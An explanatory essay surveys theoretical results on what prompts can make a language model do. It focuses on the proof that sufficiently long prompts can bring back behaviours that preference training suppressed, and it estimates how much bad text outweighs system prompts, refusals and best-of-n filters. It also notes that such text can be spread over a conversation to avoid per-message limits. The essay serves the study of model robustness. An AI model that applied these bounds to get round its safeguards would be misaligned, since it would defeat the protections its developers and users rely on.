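# Which language model behaviors can a prompt reach? The theoretical results and their assumptions

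## What does it mean for a prompt to reach a behavior?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its makers fit its weights, a very large set of numbers, to a huge body of writing, and normally don't change them once people start using the model. The same model can still translate a contract, write a sonnet or refuse a request, depending on the text that comes before its output. The prompt is the part of that text chosen by someone other than the model, including a company's standing instructions and whatever a user types.

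Most apparent disagreements among theoretical results on prompting come from different definitions of "prompt", "behavior" and "reach". *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that one fixed transformer (the network design behind most current language models) can compute every computable function, given a suitable prompt for each. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that text prompts cannot make a fixed transformer solve every task. Both results can hold because Yu and colleagues cap the length of the prompt while Qiu and colleagues do not, and because the two papers measure success differently.

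### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as words or parts of words. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate byte-pair encoding, the usual way of choosing tokens, on the string "abcababc". The most frequent neighboring pair is "ab", so the method adds a symbol d for it, which shortens the string to "dcddc". Adding a symbol e for "dc" then shortens it to "ede". On English web text, the same procedure expands an alphabet of about a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that the network uses in its computations.

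Given some tokens, the network produces a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token v:

P(v | context) = exp(zᵥ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, which the user or operator sets. The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. A prompt enters this formula only as part of the context, so it changes the input to the function P without changing P itself.

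The model can generate text by sampling, which means drawing the next token at random according to P, appending it and repeating. It can also use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Sampling becomes greedy decoding as τ approaches zero. The context window limits how many tokens the model can take into account at once. Baptista and colleagues give 4,096 tokens, or several pages of text, for a Llama 2 model and up to 128,000 for later Llama models.

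### Hard prompts, soft prompts and prefixes

A hard prompt is a sequence of tokens from the vocabulary, so anything a person can type is a hard prompt. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ hard prompts of length ten, a finite number but far too many to try.

A soft prompt uses freely chosen vectors in place of token embeddings at the model's input. These vectors need not match any token or, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, correspond to meaningful text. Only someone with access to the model's internals can supply them. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) inserts freely chosen vectors, called a prefix, at every layer, where the computation on later tokens can use them directly.

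The three kinds are nested. A hard prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors are all token embeddings. A soft prompt at the start of the input is equivalent to a prefix made of the vectors it produces at each layer. A proof that some hard prompt achieves a result therefore also holds for soft prompts and prefixes, and a proof that no prefix can achieve it rules out the other two. Neither inference works in reverse, because a prefix may achieve a result that no hard prompt can.

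The extra freedom has a measurable effect even in a tiny case. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks on sequences of coin flips with random biases, then looked for six-symbol prompts that would prepare them for a coin with a bias of 0.2. With two symbols, there are only 64 hard prompts of that length, and they tried them all. The best of them did worse than a soft prompt of the same length. Part of the reason may be that, after h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor for this training data puts the chance of heads at (h + 1)/(n + 2), so six flips can bring it to 1/8 or 2/8 but not to 0.2.

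Results about soft prompts do not necessarily apply to typed prompts. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) show that for almost all settings of the weights, common transformer designs are surjective, meaning that they can produce any sequence of final-layer vectors from some sequence of input vectors. But they assume direct control of the input embeddings, and they state that their theorems do not directly apply to text prompts that work through token-by-token generation.

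### What counts as a behavior

The smallest behavior a prompt can target is a single next token. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, fix a starting text, pick a token, and look for a short prompt to place before the text so that the model continues with that token. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) describes a more demanding target, the whole list of next-token probabilities.

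A target can also be one whole string. Bhargava and colleagues describe this case with two terms from control theory, the engineering study of how inputs steer a system. The reachable set of a starting text contains the outputs that some allowed prompt can produce from it. A model is controllable if every output in a stated set is reachable from every starting text. They count only tokens that the model generates, which excludes the trivial case in which the person writing the prompt also writes the output. Their definition still allows a prompt that quotes the target string and asks the model to repeat it, so a string can be reachable without any skill on the model's part.

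People who worry about harmful output rarely care about one exact string. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) uses a behavior score, which is a function that rates a sentence from -1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some quality such as politeness. The target is the average score of the sentences the model would produce after a given prompt. This average doesn't show how the scores are spread. A model that produces sentences scoring -1 nine times in ten and +1 otherwise has an average of -0.8, as does a model whose every sentence scores -0.8.

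*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) also measures a property of the output, such as its length or formality, but studies which values a single output can take. Since there are only countably many text prompts, the reachable values can be isolated points even on a continuous scale. The paper therefore counts a value as reachable if an output can come within a chosen margin of it, for example 0.05 on a formality scale from 0 to 1.

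The most ambitious target is a function from queries to answers. The same prompt precedes every query, and the model has to answer each one correctly. Qiu and colleagues take any computable function as the target, while Yu and colleagues take a finite list of query-answer pairs. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, take continuous functions that assign a number to each point of a bounded region, and require an output close to the right number.

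### What counts as reaching it

Suppose a model has three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and produces two-token outputs. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the scores depend only on the prompt and the temperature is 1. After prompt P the scores are 4, 1 and 0, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Prompt Q swaps the scores of "yes" and "no".

The output "no no" has a probability of about 0.88 under Q, where it is the greedy output, and 0.002 under P. The output "maybe maybe" has a probability of about 0.0003 under both prompts and is not the greedy output under either. All nine outputs are still possible under both prompts, because the exponential of a finite score is always above zero.

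This property is called full support: every token has a probability above zero after every context. The same argument works for a vocabulary of any size and for strings of any length. If "reach" means only a probability above zero, then every prompt reaches every string, including the empty prompt, and the theorem that a suitable prompt exists has no content. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, describe a striking consequence. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, always encodes "than" as a single token, so the pair "tha" and "n" can never stand for that word in training data, however much there is. A softmax model still gives the pair some probability. (Many deployed systems set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before they sample, and for them full support fails.)

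Informative results use a stronger sense of "reach". One option is to require a probability near one. Yu and colleagues do this by bounding the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. For a single query, a loss of 0.1 means a probability of e^(-0.1), or about 0.90. For a list of queries, they bound the average loss, which allows the loss on some queries to be much higher. If the average over 100 queries is 0.1 and 99 of the losses are close to zero, the remaining query can have a loss close to 10, which means a probability of about 0.00005.

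Wolf and colleagues require the average behavior score to come as close as desired to some negative value, or to fall below it. When that value is -1, bad sentences must together have a probability near one, though any particular one may remain rare. For instance, if the average is -0.98, sentences that score -0.8 or better have at most a tenth of the probability. Wolf and colleagues prove that long enough prompts can meet this requirement for a behavior that training has suppressed but not removed, under assumptions about how the model's distribution divides into well-behaved and ill-behaved components.

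The other option is to require that the target be the greedy output. Bhargava and colleagues do this because it makes the model deterministic and the mathematics simpler. A string with a probability above one half is always the greedy output, since each of its tokens must also have a probability above one half. But a greedy string can be very improbable, especially if it is long. In a model with a three-token vocabulary, the greedy token may have a probability of only 0.34, and a greedy string of ten such tokens would come up in about 2 of every 100,000 samples. The greedy string may also not be the most probable one. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, greedy decoding starts with "yes". If each continuation of "yes" then has a probability of about a third, the greedy string has a probability of about 0.2. The string "no no" is more probable, at 0.36, if a second "no" follows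 the first with a probability of 0.9. A proof about greedy outputs is therefore of little use for predicting what a user sees when the system samples.

### One prompt for all queries, or one for each

If the right answer to one query is "yes" and the right answer to another is "no", then one of the earlier prompts P and Q works for the first query and the other works for the second, but neither works for both. In this case, "for every query there is a prompt that works" is true, but "there is a prompt that works for every query" is false.

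The gap is just as wide in realistic cases. Someone who can write a new prompt for each multiplication problem can put "the answer is 391" before 17 × 23, so the model only has to copy it. A single prompt for all such problems has to get the model to multiply.

Li and Liang make the same distinction between two uses of soft vectors. Earlier researchers had found a separate vector for each sentence, from which a language model would reconstruct that sentence. But a prefix has to work for every instance of a task, such as every data table the model has to describe.

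Qiu and colleagues state that there is a transformer such that, for every computable function, there is a prompt such that, for every input, the model's greedy output contains the function's value. This order rules out some trivial ways of making the statement true. The same prompt must work for every input, so it cannot list the answers, because it is finite and the inputs may be infinitely many. The same transformer must work for every function, and it is also finite, so it cannot store them all. The encoding of the input and the decoding of the output cannot compute every function either, because both must run in time proportional to the length of what they process, and many functions take longer than that to compute.

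Yu and colleagues also use one prompt for all the queries in a task. Their tasks are finite, so a long enough prompt could hold every answer, but Yu and colleagues let the prompt's length grow only as a fixed power of the length of the longest answer. Controllability uses the weaker order, which permits a new prompt for every pairing of a starting text with a desired output.

The results also differ in which models they cover. A proof that "there is a transformer" with some ability lets the theorist design the weights, with no guarantee that training would produce them. Qiu and colleagues prove a result of this kind. So does *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), which describes a specially built eight-layer transformer whose prompts let it approximate continuous functions. Hsu and Lai instead draw the weights of a one-layer network at random and prove that, with probability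 one, a suitable soft prompt exists for each function in their class. Wolf and colleagues make a claim about any model that meets their assumptions, but whether a given model meets them remains open.

The table sets out the main families of results in these terms.

| Family | Kind of prompt | Target | Sense of "reach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed behaviors (Wolf and colleagues) | Hard | Average behavior score | Average as close as desired to a negative value, or below it |
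| Control theory (Bhargava and colleagues) | Hard, before a fixed starting text | One next token or one string | Greedy output; a new prompt for each case |
| Measured controllability (Cheng and colleagues) | Mainly hard | A measured property of one output | Value obtained within a margin; a new prompt for each case |
| Surjectivity (Jiang and Haghtalab) | Soft, making up the whole input | Sequence of final-layer vectors | Exact match; a new input for each output |
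| Universal approximation (Hsu and Lai) | Soft | Function from queries to numbers | Output within a chosen error; one prompt for all queries |
| Turing completeness (Qiu and colleagues) | Hard | Any computable function | Greedy output; one prompt for all queries |
| Limits of hard prompts (Yu and colleagues) | Hard, of capped length | Finite list of query-answer pairs | Low average loss, with a separate greedy version; one prompt for all queries |

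## Can a long enough prompt bring out a behavior that training has suppressed?

During pretraining, a language model learns from text, some of which is rude, deceptive or dangerous. Developers of chat models then train the model to give responses that people prefer, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This second stage makes bad responses rare, but the model may still be able to produce them. Wolf and colleagues prove that if a bad behavior remains as a separate component of the model's distribution over text, some prompt will bring it back. This prompt may need only a few sentences.

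### A model as a mixture of two components

The proof starts by writing the distribution of the unprompted model as a weighted sum:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Wolf and colleagues suggest thinking of the components as groups of sources in the training data, with a forum full of insults in P₋ and an encyclopedia in P₊. The sum applies to whole texts, so it is as if the model picked one component at the start, with probability α for P₋, and wrote the entire text from it.

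There are many ways to split a distribution like this, but the theorem requires a split that meets certain conditions. The weight α must be above zero, though it can be tiny. P₋ must also stay bad after every possible prompt, meaning its average behavior score never rises above some negative number γ, such as -0.8.

The last condition is that text from P₋ must keep giving itself away. Suppose someone draws several sentences from P₋, then one more, and compares the probability of the new sentence under P₋ with its probability under P₊. The logarithm of the ratio measures how strongly the sentence points to P₋. Its average, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, must be greater than some positive number β however many sentences came before. This number is the distinguishability of the components. If β is 5, a typical sentence from P₋ is at least about e⁵, or 150, times as probable under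 P₋ as under P₊. (All logarithms here are natural.)

### The theorem and its proof

Wolf and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that under these conditions, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the average behavior score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. So the prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋ does. The theorem covers only the next sentence. To cover longer outputs, Wolf and colleagues would score paragraphs instead of sentences, which would change the values of α and β.

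The theorem requires suitable values of β and γ, as well as a positive probability of the behavior in the base model. People often cite it without the conditions on β and γ. For example, *Emergence World* (2026), a paper on a platform for testing AI agents over long periods, describes it as covering any behavior with a positive probability in the base model.

The proof uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. After a prompt s, the model's distribution is still a weighted sum of the two components, but the weight of P₋ has changed from α to a new value w:

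log [w/(1 − w)] = log [α/(1 − α)] + log [P₋(s)/P₊(s)]

The left side is the log-odds of P₋. With no prompt, they are about -log(1/α) when α is small. A prompt raises them if it is more probable under P₋ than under P₊.

Each sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than β to the log-odds on average, so a prompt of k sentences has an expected total of more than βk. At least one prompt must add at least the average amount, and the proof uses that prompt. It therefore takes about log(1/α)/β sentences to bring the log-odds up to zero, where the two components have equal weight.

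A few more sentences make P₋ dominate. Behavior scores lie between -1 and +1, so the model's average score differs from that of P₋ by at most 2(1 − w). Wolf and colleagues choose a prompt for which P₊(s)/P₋(s) is below αε/4, which makes the difference smaller than ε. Taking the logarithm of αε/4 gives the three terms in the formula. (The proof has some slack, and log 2 would do in place of log 4.)

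Suppose log(1/α) = 20 (α is about two in a billion), β = 5 and ε = 0.1. The formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.7, which rounds up to 5 sentences. The table shows the effect of each added sentence, assuming that each adds exactly 5 to the log-odds, that every sentence from P₋ scores -1 and that every sentence from P₊ scores +1.

| Sentences in the prompt | Log-odds of P₋ | Weight of P₋ | Average behavior score |
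|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -20 | 0.000000002 | 1.00 |
| 1 | -15 | 0.0000003 | 1.00 |
| 2 | -10 | 0.00005 | 1.00 |
| 3 | -5 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.993 | -0.99 |

Almost all of the change comes in the fourth and fifth sentences. Someone who tested this model with prompts of up to three sentences would see bad output less than 1% of the time, and might conclude that such prompts have little effect.

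The required length depends far more on β than on α. If training made P₋ a million times rarer, log(1/α) would rise by 13.8, which would add only about 3 sentences. But if β were 0.1 instead of 5, the formula would give 237 sentences. At 20 tokens per sentence, that is about 4,700 tokens, too many for a Llama 2 model's context window. These lengths are upper bounds, so shorter prompts may also work.

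Theorem 1 guarantees only that one suitable prompt exists. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues show that most long prompts from P₋ work if the total evidence doesn't vary too much between prompts, meaning that its variance is less than σ² times the number of sentences. A random prompt from P₋ then works with probability at least 1 − δ once its length exceeds both 4σ²/(β²δ) and twice the length in Theorem 1. If σ equals β and δ is 0.1, the first threshold is 40 sentences. But nobody can draw from the true P₋ of a real model, so the result doesn't settle how hard it is to find a suitable prompt in practice.

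### System prompts, conversations and choosing among responses

Companies often place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Wolf and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers a system prompt s₀ drawn from P₊. Each of its sentences is evidence for P₊, and the user's text has to outweigh that evidence. In the version published in 2024, Wolf and colleagues give the required length as

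(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) + (β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

where |s₀| is the number of sentences in the system prompt and β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence for P₊ in each of them. The square-root term allows for system prompts that happen to favor P₊ more than average, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. (An earlier version of the paper prints log 1/δ in place of log 1/ε, but the proof leads to ε.)

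The final 1 is for an extra bad sentence at the start of the user's text. Theorem 2 assumes that the components are distinguishable after any text that ends in a bad sentence, and the extra sentence makes this assumption apply. The theorem also assumes that every bad sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊.

Suppose β is 20, β′ is 30, σ² is 50 and δ is 0.1. A system prompt of ten sentences then adds 15 + 3.5 + 1, or about 20 sentences, to the required length. The protection grows with the length of the system prompt but is always finite.

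In a conversation, P₊ has nearly all the weight at first, so the model is likely to refuse a bad request. The refusal then becomes part of the text the model conditions on and counts as further evidence for P₊. Theorem 3 adds a term for each reply, much like the term for the system prompt. With the same numbers and five replies of three sentences each, the user needs about 10 more sentences per reply, or 49 in all. The user can spread them over the conversation, so a moderate limit on the length of each message would not rule out the attack.

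Theorem 4 covers a filter that generates n responses to each prompt and shows the user the one with the best behavior score. Wolf and colleagues reason that a bad response gets through only if all n come from P₋, which happens with probability wⁿ. To keep this probability close to one, the prompt must make 1 − w about n times smaller, which takes (log n)/β more sentences. With β = 5, choosing the best of 100 responses adds less than one sentence to the prompt needed.

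This reasoning assumes that every response from P₋ is bad, but the theorem's conditions do not guarantee this. For example, γ = -0.8 allows one in ten responses from P₋ to score +1. The chance that 100 responses from P₋ are all bad is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000, so the filter would nearly always find a good response even if every response came from P₋. Theorem 4 is therefore reliable only when P₋ almost never produces a good response.

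### The experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their account mainly on Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta released in 2023, so their numbers come from a model that is now several generations old.

There is no natural way to extract the true components from a model, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins. They used the unmodified chat model for P₊ and, for P₋, a copy fine-tuned on statements that show the bad side of a behavior, such as a lack of agreeableness. They drew prompts of various lengths from the stand-in for P₋, generated 64 continuations of eight tokens for each, and averaged the evidence distinguishing the two models.

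For agreeableness, the average evidence stayed between about 20 and 30 per sentence, so Wolf and colleagues estimated β ≈ 20 and β′ ≈ 30. The variance grew by at most about 50 per sentence, so they estimated σ² ≈ 50. For anti-immigration statements, β was about half as large. The estimates of β′ and σ are a poor fit for Theorem 2 because they were measured on text drawn from P₋, while the theorem needs values for text drawn from P₊. Either value could differ between the two.

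A second experiment tested whether the chat model would converge to the bad stand-in. If the theory is right, the KL divergence between P₋ and the full model should start near log(1/α), fall by about β with each sentence, and level off near zero after log(1/α)/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues fitted a line to the divergence over the first three sentences and estimated log(1/α)/β at about 3.

They also generated 32 responses after each sentence of ten prompts and sorted them by hand into good and bad, judging only the first sentence of each response. The share of good responses dropped at about the predicted prompt length. Llama's default system prompt delayed the drop by about one sentence.

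A few sentences of bad text changed the behavior of a chat model, and the change had roughly the predicted shape. However, the estimates are inconsistent, which weakens this evidence for the theorem. A ratio of 3 and a β of 20 would imply that log(1/α) is 60, but Wolf and colleagues put it between 18 and 30. The ratio and β probably come from different stand-ins, so they don't describe a single pair of components.

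The stand-ins differed in how Wolf and colleagues formatted the training statements. In the first experiment, they separated the statements with periods and line breaks. They chose this format because a long run of bad text in it did not change the chat model's behavior, so the model could serve as P₊. In the second, they used the chat model's markers for the start and end of a user's turn, and a long run of bad text did change the same model's behavior.

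That means the result depended on the choice of stand-in, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to the model's true components. The experiment shows that some bad text can shift a chat model, but not that the model's distribution is a sum of two components that meet the conditions.

Wolf and colleagues offer more evidence for the split. They looked at the internal vectors that Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) compute for good and bad statements, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. Its average accuracy across 100 behaviors was about 95%, so the models clearly represent the difference. But softmax is not linear, so two clusters of vectors do not automatically become two terms in a sum of probabilities. Wolf and colleagues get from the clusters to the sum with an approximate argument that needs further assumptions about the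 vectors.

### Does preference training make bad behavior easier to bring out?

Wolf and colleagues repeated the second experiment on the pretrained version of Llama 2 13B, which had not gone through RLHF. This model gave some bad responses after a single sentence, and the share of bad responses rose smoothly as the prompt grew. The chat model gave only good responses after one sentence, and its share of bad responses then rose more abruptly. The estimated β for the pretrained model was between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the chat model's.

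From this comparison they conjecture that RLHF lowers α, which lengthens the required prompt, but raises β, which shortens it. Suppose log(1/α) rises from 4 to 20 while β rises from 1 to 5. Without a prompt, P₋ becomes about nine million times rarer, but log(1/α)/β is still 4, so a prompt still needs four sentences to give the components equal weight.

Wolf and colleagues leave the conjecture open, but it is plausible. The more rarely a well-behaved component produces insults, the more strongly an insult suggests that the text comes from a different component. The fivefold difference in β is weak support, though, because the two experiments differed in prompt format as well as in the model's training. Wolf and colleagues used turn markers for the chat model and line breaks for the pretrained one, for which the markers had no special meaning. Format alone had already determined whether the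 chat model produced the suppressed behavior, so it could also account for part of the difference.

### Later tests

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested a closely related idea in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They put a growing number of examples of a behavior into the prompt and fitted a formula based on Bayes' rule to the results. One of its parameters is the prior, the weight of the behavior before any examples, which corresponds to α. Other parameters determine how much each example adds to the log-odds, so they correspond to β.

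Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on personality questions and harmful requests. Tuning had lowered the prior of unsafe behaviors, but with enough examples in the prompt, their estimated weight still rose to its maximum. They conclude that tuning changed the prior but not the model's knowledge of the behaviors. This supports the first half of Wolf and colleagues' conjecture, that α falls, but not the second half, that β rises.

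Arora and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on text from five artificial sources. Fine-tuning these models on a small amount of text from one source mainly changed the prior. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, also changed how well the model predicted text from each source, including the preferred one. So preference training can change more than α, though not necessarily in the direction the conjecture predicts.

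A good fit to the formula doesn't show that a model follows Bayes' rule. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian basis. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, answering yes-or-no questions, and measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit the persona. As the number of examples grew, this probability rose slowly, then quickly, and then leveled off, as the weight of P₋ does in the proof of Theorem 1.

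They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal computations to push it toward or away from a persona. In their account, steering raises or lowers the starting log-odds, while examples add evidence. Their formula matched the results for steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples the model needed before the persona became the more likely choice, with a correlation of 0.97. Both tests used new steering strengths on personas that the formula had already been fitted to, so they do not show that anyone could predict how many examples a new behavior would need.

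The total evidence from N examples grew as N raised to a power less than one, so later examples added less to the log-odds than earlier ones. In the simple version of the theorem, every example adds the same amount. Wolf and colleagues had allowed for a similar decline in an appendix, where the evidence from each sentence may shrink as the prompt grows.

If the evidence per sentence is at least β/n^η in a prompt of n sentences, with η between 0 and 1, the total is at least βn^(1−η). This bound grows without limit, so a long enough prompt still works, but it may have to be much longer. In the example with log(1/α) = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, setting η to 0.5 raises the length guaranteed to be enough from 5 sentences to 23. With β = 0.1, it rises from 237 to about 56,000. The rate at which the evidence fades can therefore determine whether a prompt of the guaranteed length fits in a model's context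 window.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) looks for the same process inside instruction-tuned models. It tracks an internal vector as the prompt fills with statements that a certain persona would make. The vector moved toward the direction associated with that persona, and its coefficient on that direction reached 0.96 on average, where 1 would be a complete match. But a pretrained model's prior over personas is unknown, so the test could not establish whether the vector moved as far as Bayes' rule requires.

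Small models trained on artificial data avoid this problem, because the experimenter sets the prior. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that usually followed a simple rule but sometimes needed a richer one. After further training, the models were slower to take up the richer rule. The new data changed the prior, and the training objective changed how sharp the predictions were. The suppressed response to the richer rule was largely recoverable.

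## Is a nonzero probability enough by itself?

In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues write that, within their framework, suitable prompts exist for any behavior the model has a finite probability of exhibiting. People often summarize this result without the framework, as the claim that any behavior with a nonzero probability can be elicited. That claim is false, because a model can give a behavior some probability without containing any component that would sustain the behavior.

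### A model that ignores its prompt

Suppose a model writes each sentence independently of everything before it, and each sentence has a 1% chance of being an insult. An insult scores -1 and any other sentence scores +1. If every possible sentence has a nonzero probability, so does every text, including a full page of insults. But the average score of the next sentence is 0.98 after every prompt, so no prompt can make the model more likely to insult.

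This model doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because it can't be split in the way the theorem requires. Suppose P₋ is a source that writes only insults and has a weight of 0.01. The weighted sum can then match the model on single sentences, but it has to match on whole texts. P₋ alone would give texts of two insults a total probability of 0.01, while the model gives them only 0.0001. A smaller weight fails on longer texts. Ten insults in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and since texts can have any length, no weight above zero is small enough.

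Other splits exist. For example, P₋ could consist of all texts that begin with an insult. This component has a weight of 0.01, but from the second sentence on it is as polite as the whole model, so it does not meet the condition that P₋ must stay bad after every prompt.

A second model might pick one of two sources at the start. With a probability of 1% it picks one that produces only insults, and otherwise it picks one that produces none. Both models begin with an insult 1% of the time, so someone who samples only opening sentences can't tell them apart. After one insult, the chance of another is still 1% in the first model but 100% in the second. So we can't infer much about what a prompt can do from a low rate of bad output, unless we also know whether one bad sentence makes another more likely.

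### Why a component must come to resemble the whole

The same reasoning applies to any model and any component. Since P is αP₋ plus something that cannot be negative, P(s) is at least αP₋(s) for every text s. The logarithm of P₋(s)/P(s) is therefore never more than log(1/α). Its average over texts of n sentences drawn from P₋ is the KL divergence of P₋ from P, and the chain rule of probability splits this divergence into one term per sentence:

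D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ ≤ log(1/α)

Here Dᵢ is the expected divergence between the two predictions for sentence i, after i − 1 sentences drawn from P₋. No term is negative, and the bound on their sum is the same however long the text is, so the terms must shrink toward zero. If log(1/α) is 20, at most 20 sentences can have an expected divergence of 1 or more, even in an endless text.

P₋ and the whole model must therefore come to make similar predictions, but the inequality does not determine which one changes. In the earlier example with log(1/α) = 20 and β = 5, P₋ stays bad and the whole model's predictions become more like those of P₋. The divergence is about 5 for each of the first three sentences, 4.3 for the fourth, 0.7 for the fifth and almost zero after that, for a total of 20. The model that ignores its prompt cannot change its predictions, so its components must change. A component that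 wrote only insults would add log 100, or about 4.6, with every sentence and exceed the limit of 20 at the fifth, so it cannot keep writing only insults.

The limit also exposes a problem in how Wolf and colleagues interpret their measurements on Llama 2. They took the divergence before any prompt as an estimate of log(1/α), and fitted a straight line that reached zero after about three sentences. If the divergence starts at L and falls steadily in this way, its terms are L, 2L/3 and L/3, which add up to 2L. For a true component, log(1/α) would have to be at least 2L, so the starting value is too low an estimate. (They do note that their formula for the decline is only an upper bound.)

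The inequality is a simple result related to a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Suppose two forecasters watch the same growing record, and the second gives a positive probability to every event that the first does. Then, with probability one according to the first forecaster, their forecasts of the whole future will converge.

The popular summary is wrong because "event" here includes statements about endless texts. The model that ignores its prompt gives every finite run of insults a positive probability but an endless run a probability of zero, so its predictions may never come to agree with those of a forecaster who expects endless insults. By contrast, a component P₋ with weight α always satisfies the theorem's condition, because the model gives every event at least α times the probability that P₋ does.

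*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a bound with a similar form from research on prompts that contain examples. For a mixture of N components, the prediction error is at most log(N)/τ, where τ is the context length. If the components have equal weights, log N equals log(1/α), so the bound is log(1/α) divided by the context length, which gives an average per step.

### The conditions one at a time

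Wolf and colleagues defend the existence of P₋ by treating components as groups of sources. This describes the training data reasonably well, since a hostile forum tends to stay hostile from one post to the next. But a trained network only approximates its data, and preference training then changes the network by rewarding some responses over others. Such training might teach a model to return to politeness after a few bad sentences, whatever came before. Every insult would still have a positive probability, but the model would no longer have a persistently bad component.

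Taken literally, the requirement that P₋ stay bad after every prompt is very strong, because it covers recipes, condolences and apologies, and even a rude forum member may answer some of these kindly. However, the proof of Theorem 1 applies the requirement only to the prompt it constructs. It would therefore be enough for P₋ to stay bad after most of the text it would itself generate, and for the total evidence not to vary too much between prompts. Theorems 2 and 3 also require P₋ to stay bad after a polite system prompt or after the model's own refusals.

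The last condition is that evidence for P₋ over P₊ must keep accumulating. This is compatible with the chain-rule limit, which concerns the divergence of P₋ from the whole model, because P₋ can remain far from P₊ forever while the whole model converges to P₋.

The relaxed version of this condition, in which the nth sentence contributes evidence of β/n^η, covers values of η below 1. At η = 1, the total evidence grows roughly as β log n, so a long enough prompt still exists, but it may be too long to be practical. With log(1/α) = 20, ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the guaranteed length is about 20 billion sentences. If the evidence falls as β/n², the expected total never exceeds 1.64β. With β = 5, that limit is 8.2, short of the 20 needed to give the two components equal weight, so the proof no longer supplies a prompt. A persistent bad component with a positive weight is therefore not enough for the proof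 if the evidence fades too quickly.

### Do language models behave like mixtures?

If a model's distribution over whole texts is a weighted sum, the weights necessarily follow Bayes' rule. But the sum may not have components that persist and differ enough. The best evidence on this comes from work on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces in-context learning to the coherence of training documents. Biographies, for example, usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such a document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. The same inference helps it continue a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie.

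In their theory, each training document comes from one hidden concept, which governs a hidden Markov model (a simple random process with unobserved states). They assume that the language model fits this distribution exactly. A prompt made of separate examples is still unusual text, since biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more evidence about the concept than the odd format takes away. They also trained small networks on artificial data of this kind, and these learned from examples in the prompt. Experiments with altered data showed that the hidden concepts were crucial to this ability. This fits the counterexample above, where a prompt reveals nothing because there is nothing persistent to infer.

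Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, replace the limit of infinitely many examples with a finite number that grows only polynomially as the allowed error shrinks. They drop the hidden Markov models and allow any mixture of tasks in which every task has a minimum weight and every token a minimum probability. Within each task, passages separated by a line break must be nearly independent. Wies and colleagues point out that the mixture as a whole need not have this independence, because an earlier passage still shows which task is under way and so can affect the model's predictions for later ones. They also cite experiments in which random labels on the examples barely hurt performance, which suggests that the examples mainly identify a task the model has already learned.

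Both theories make strong assumptions about training. Wies and colleagues allow for imperfect training, but they require the model's predictions to be nearly right after every possible context, including those that never occur in the data. Training does little to ensure this, and prompts written to bring out suppressed behavior are often unlike ordinary text.

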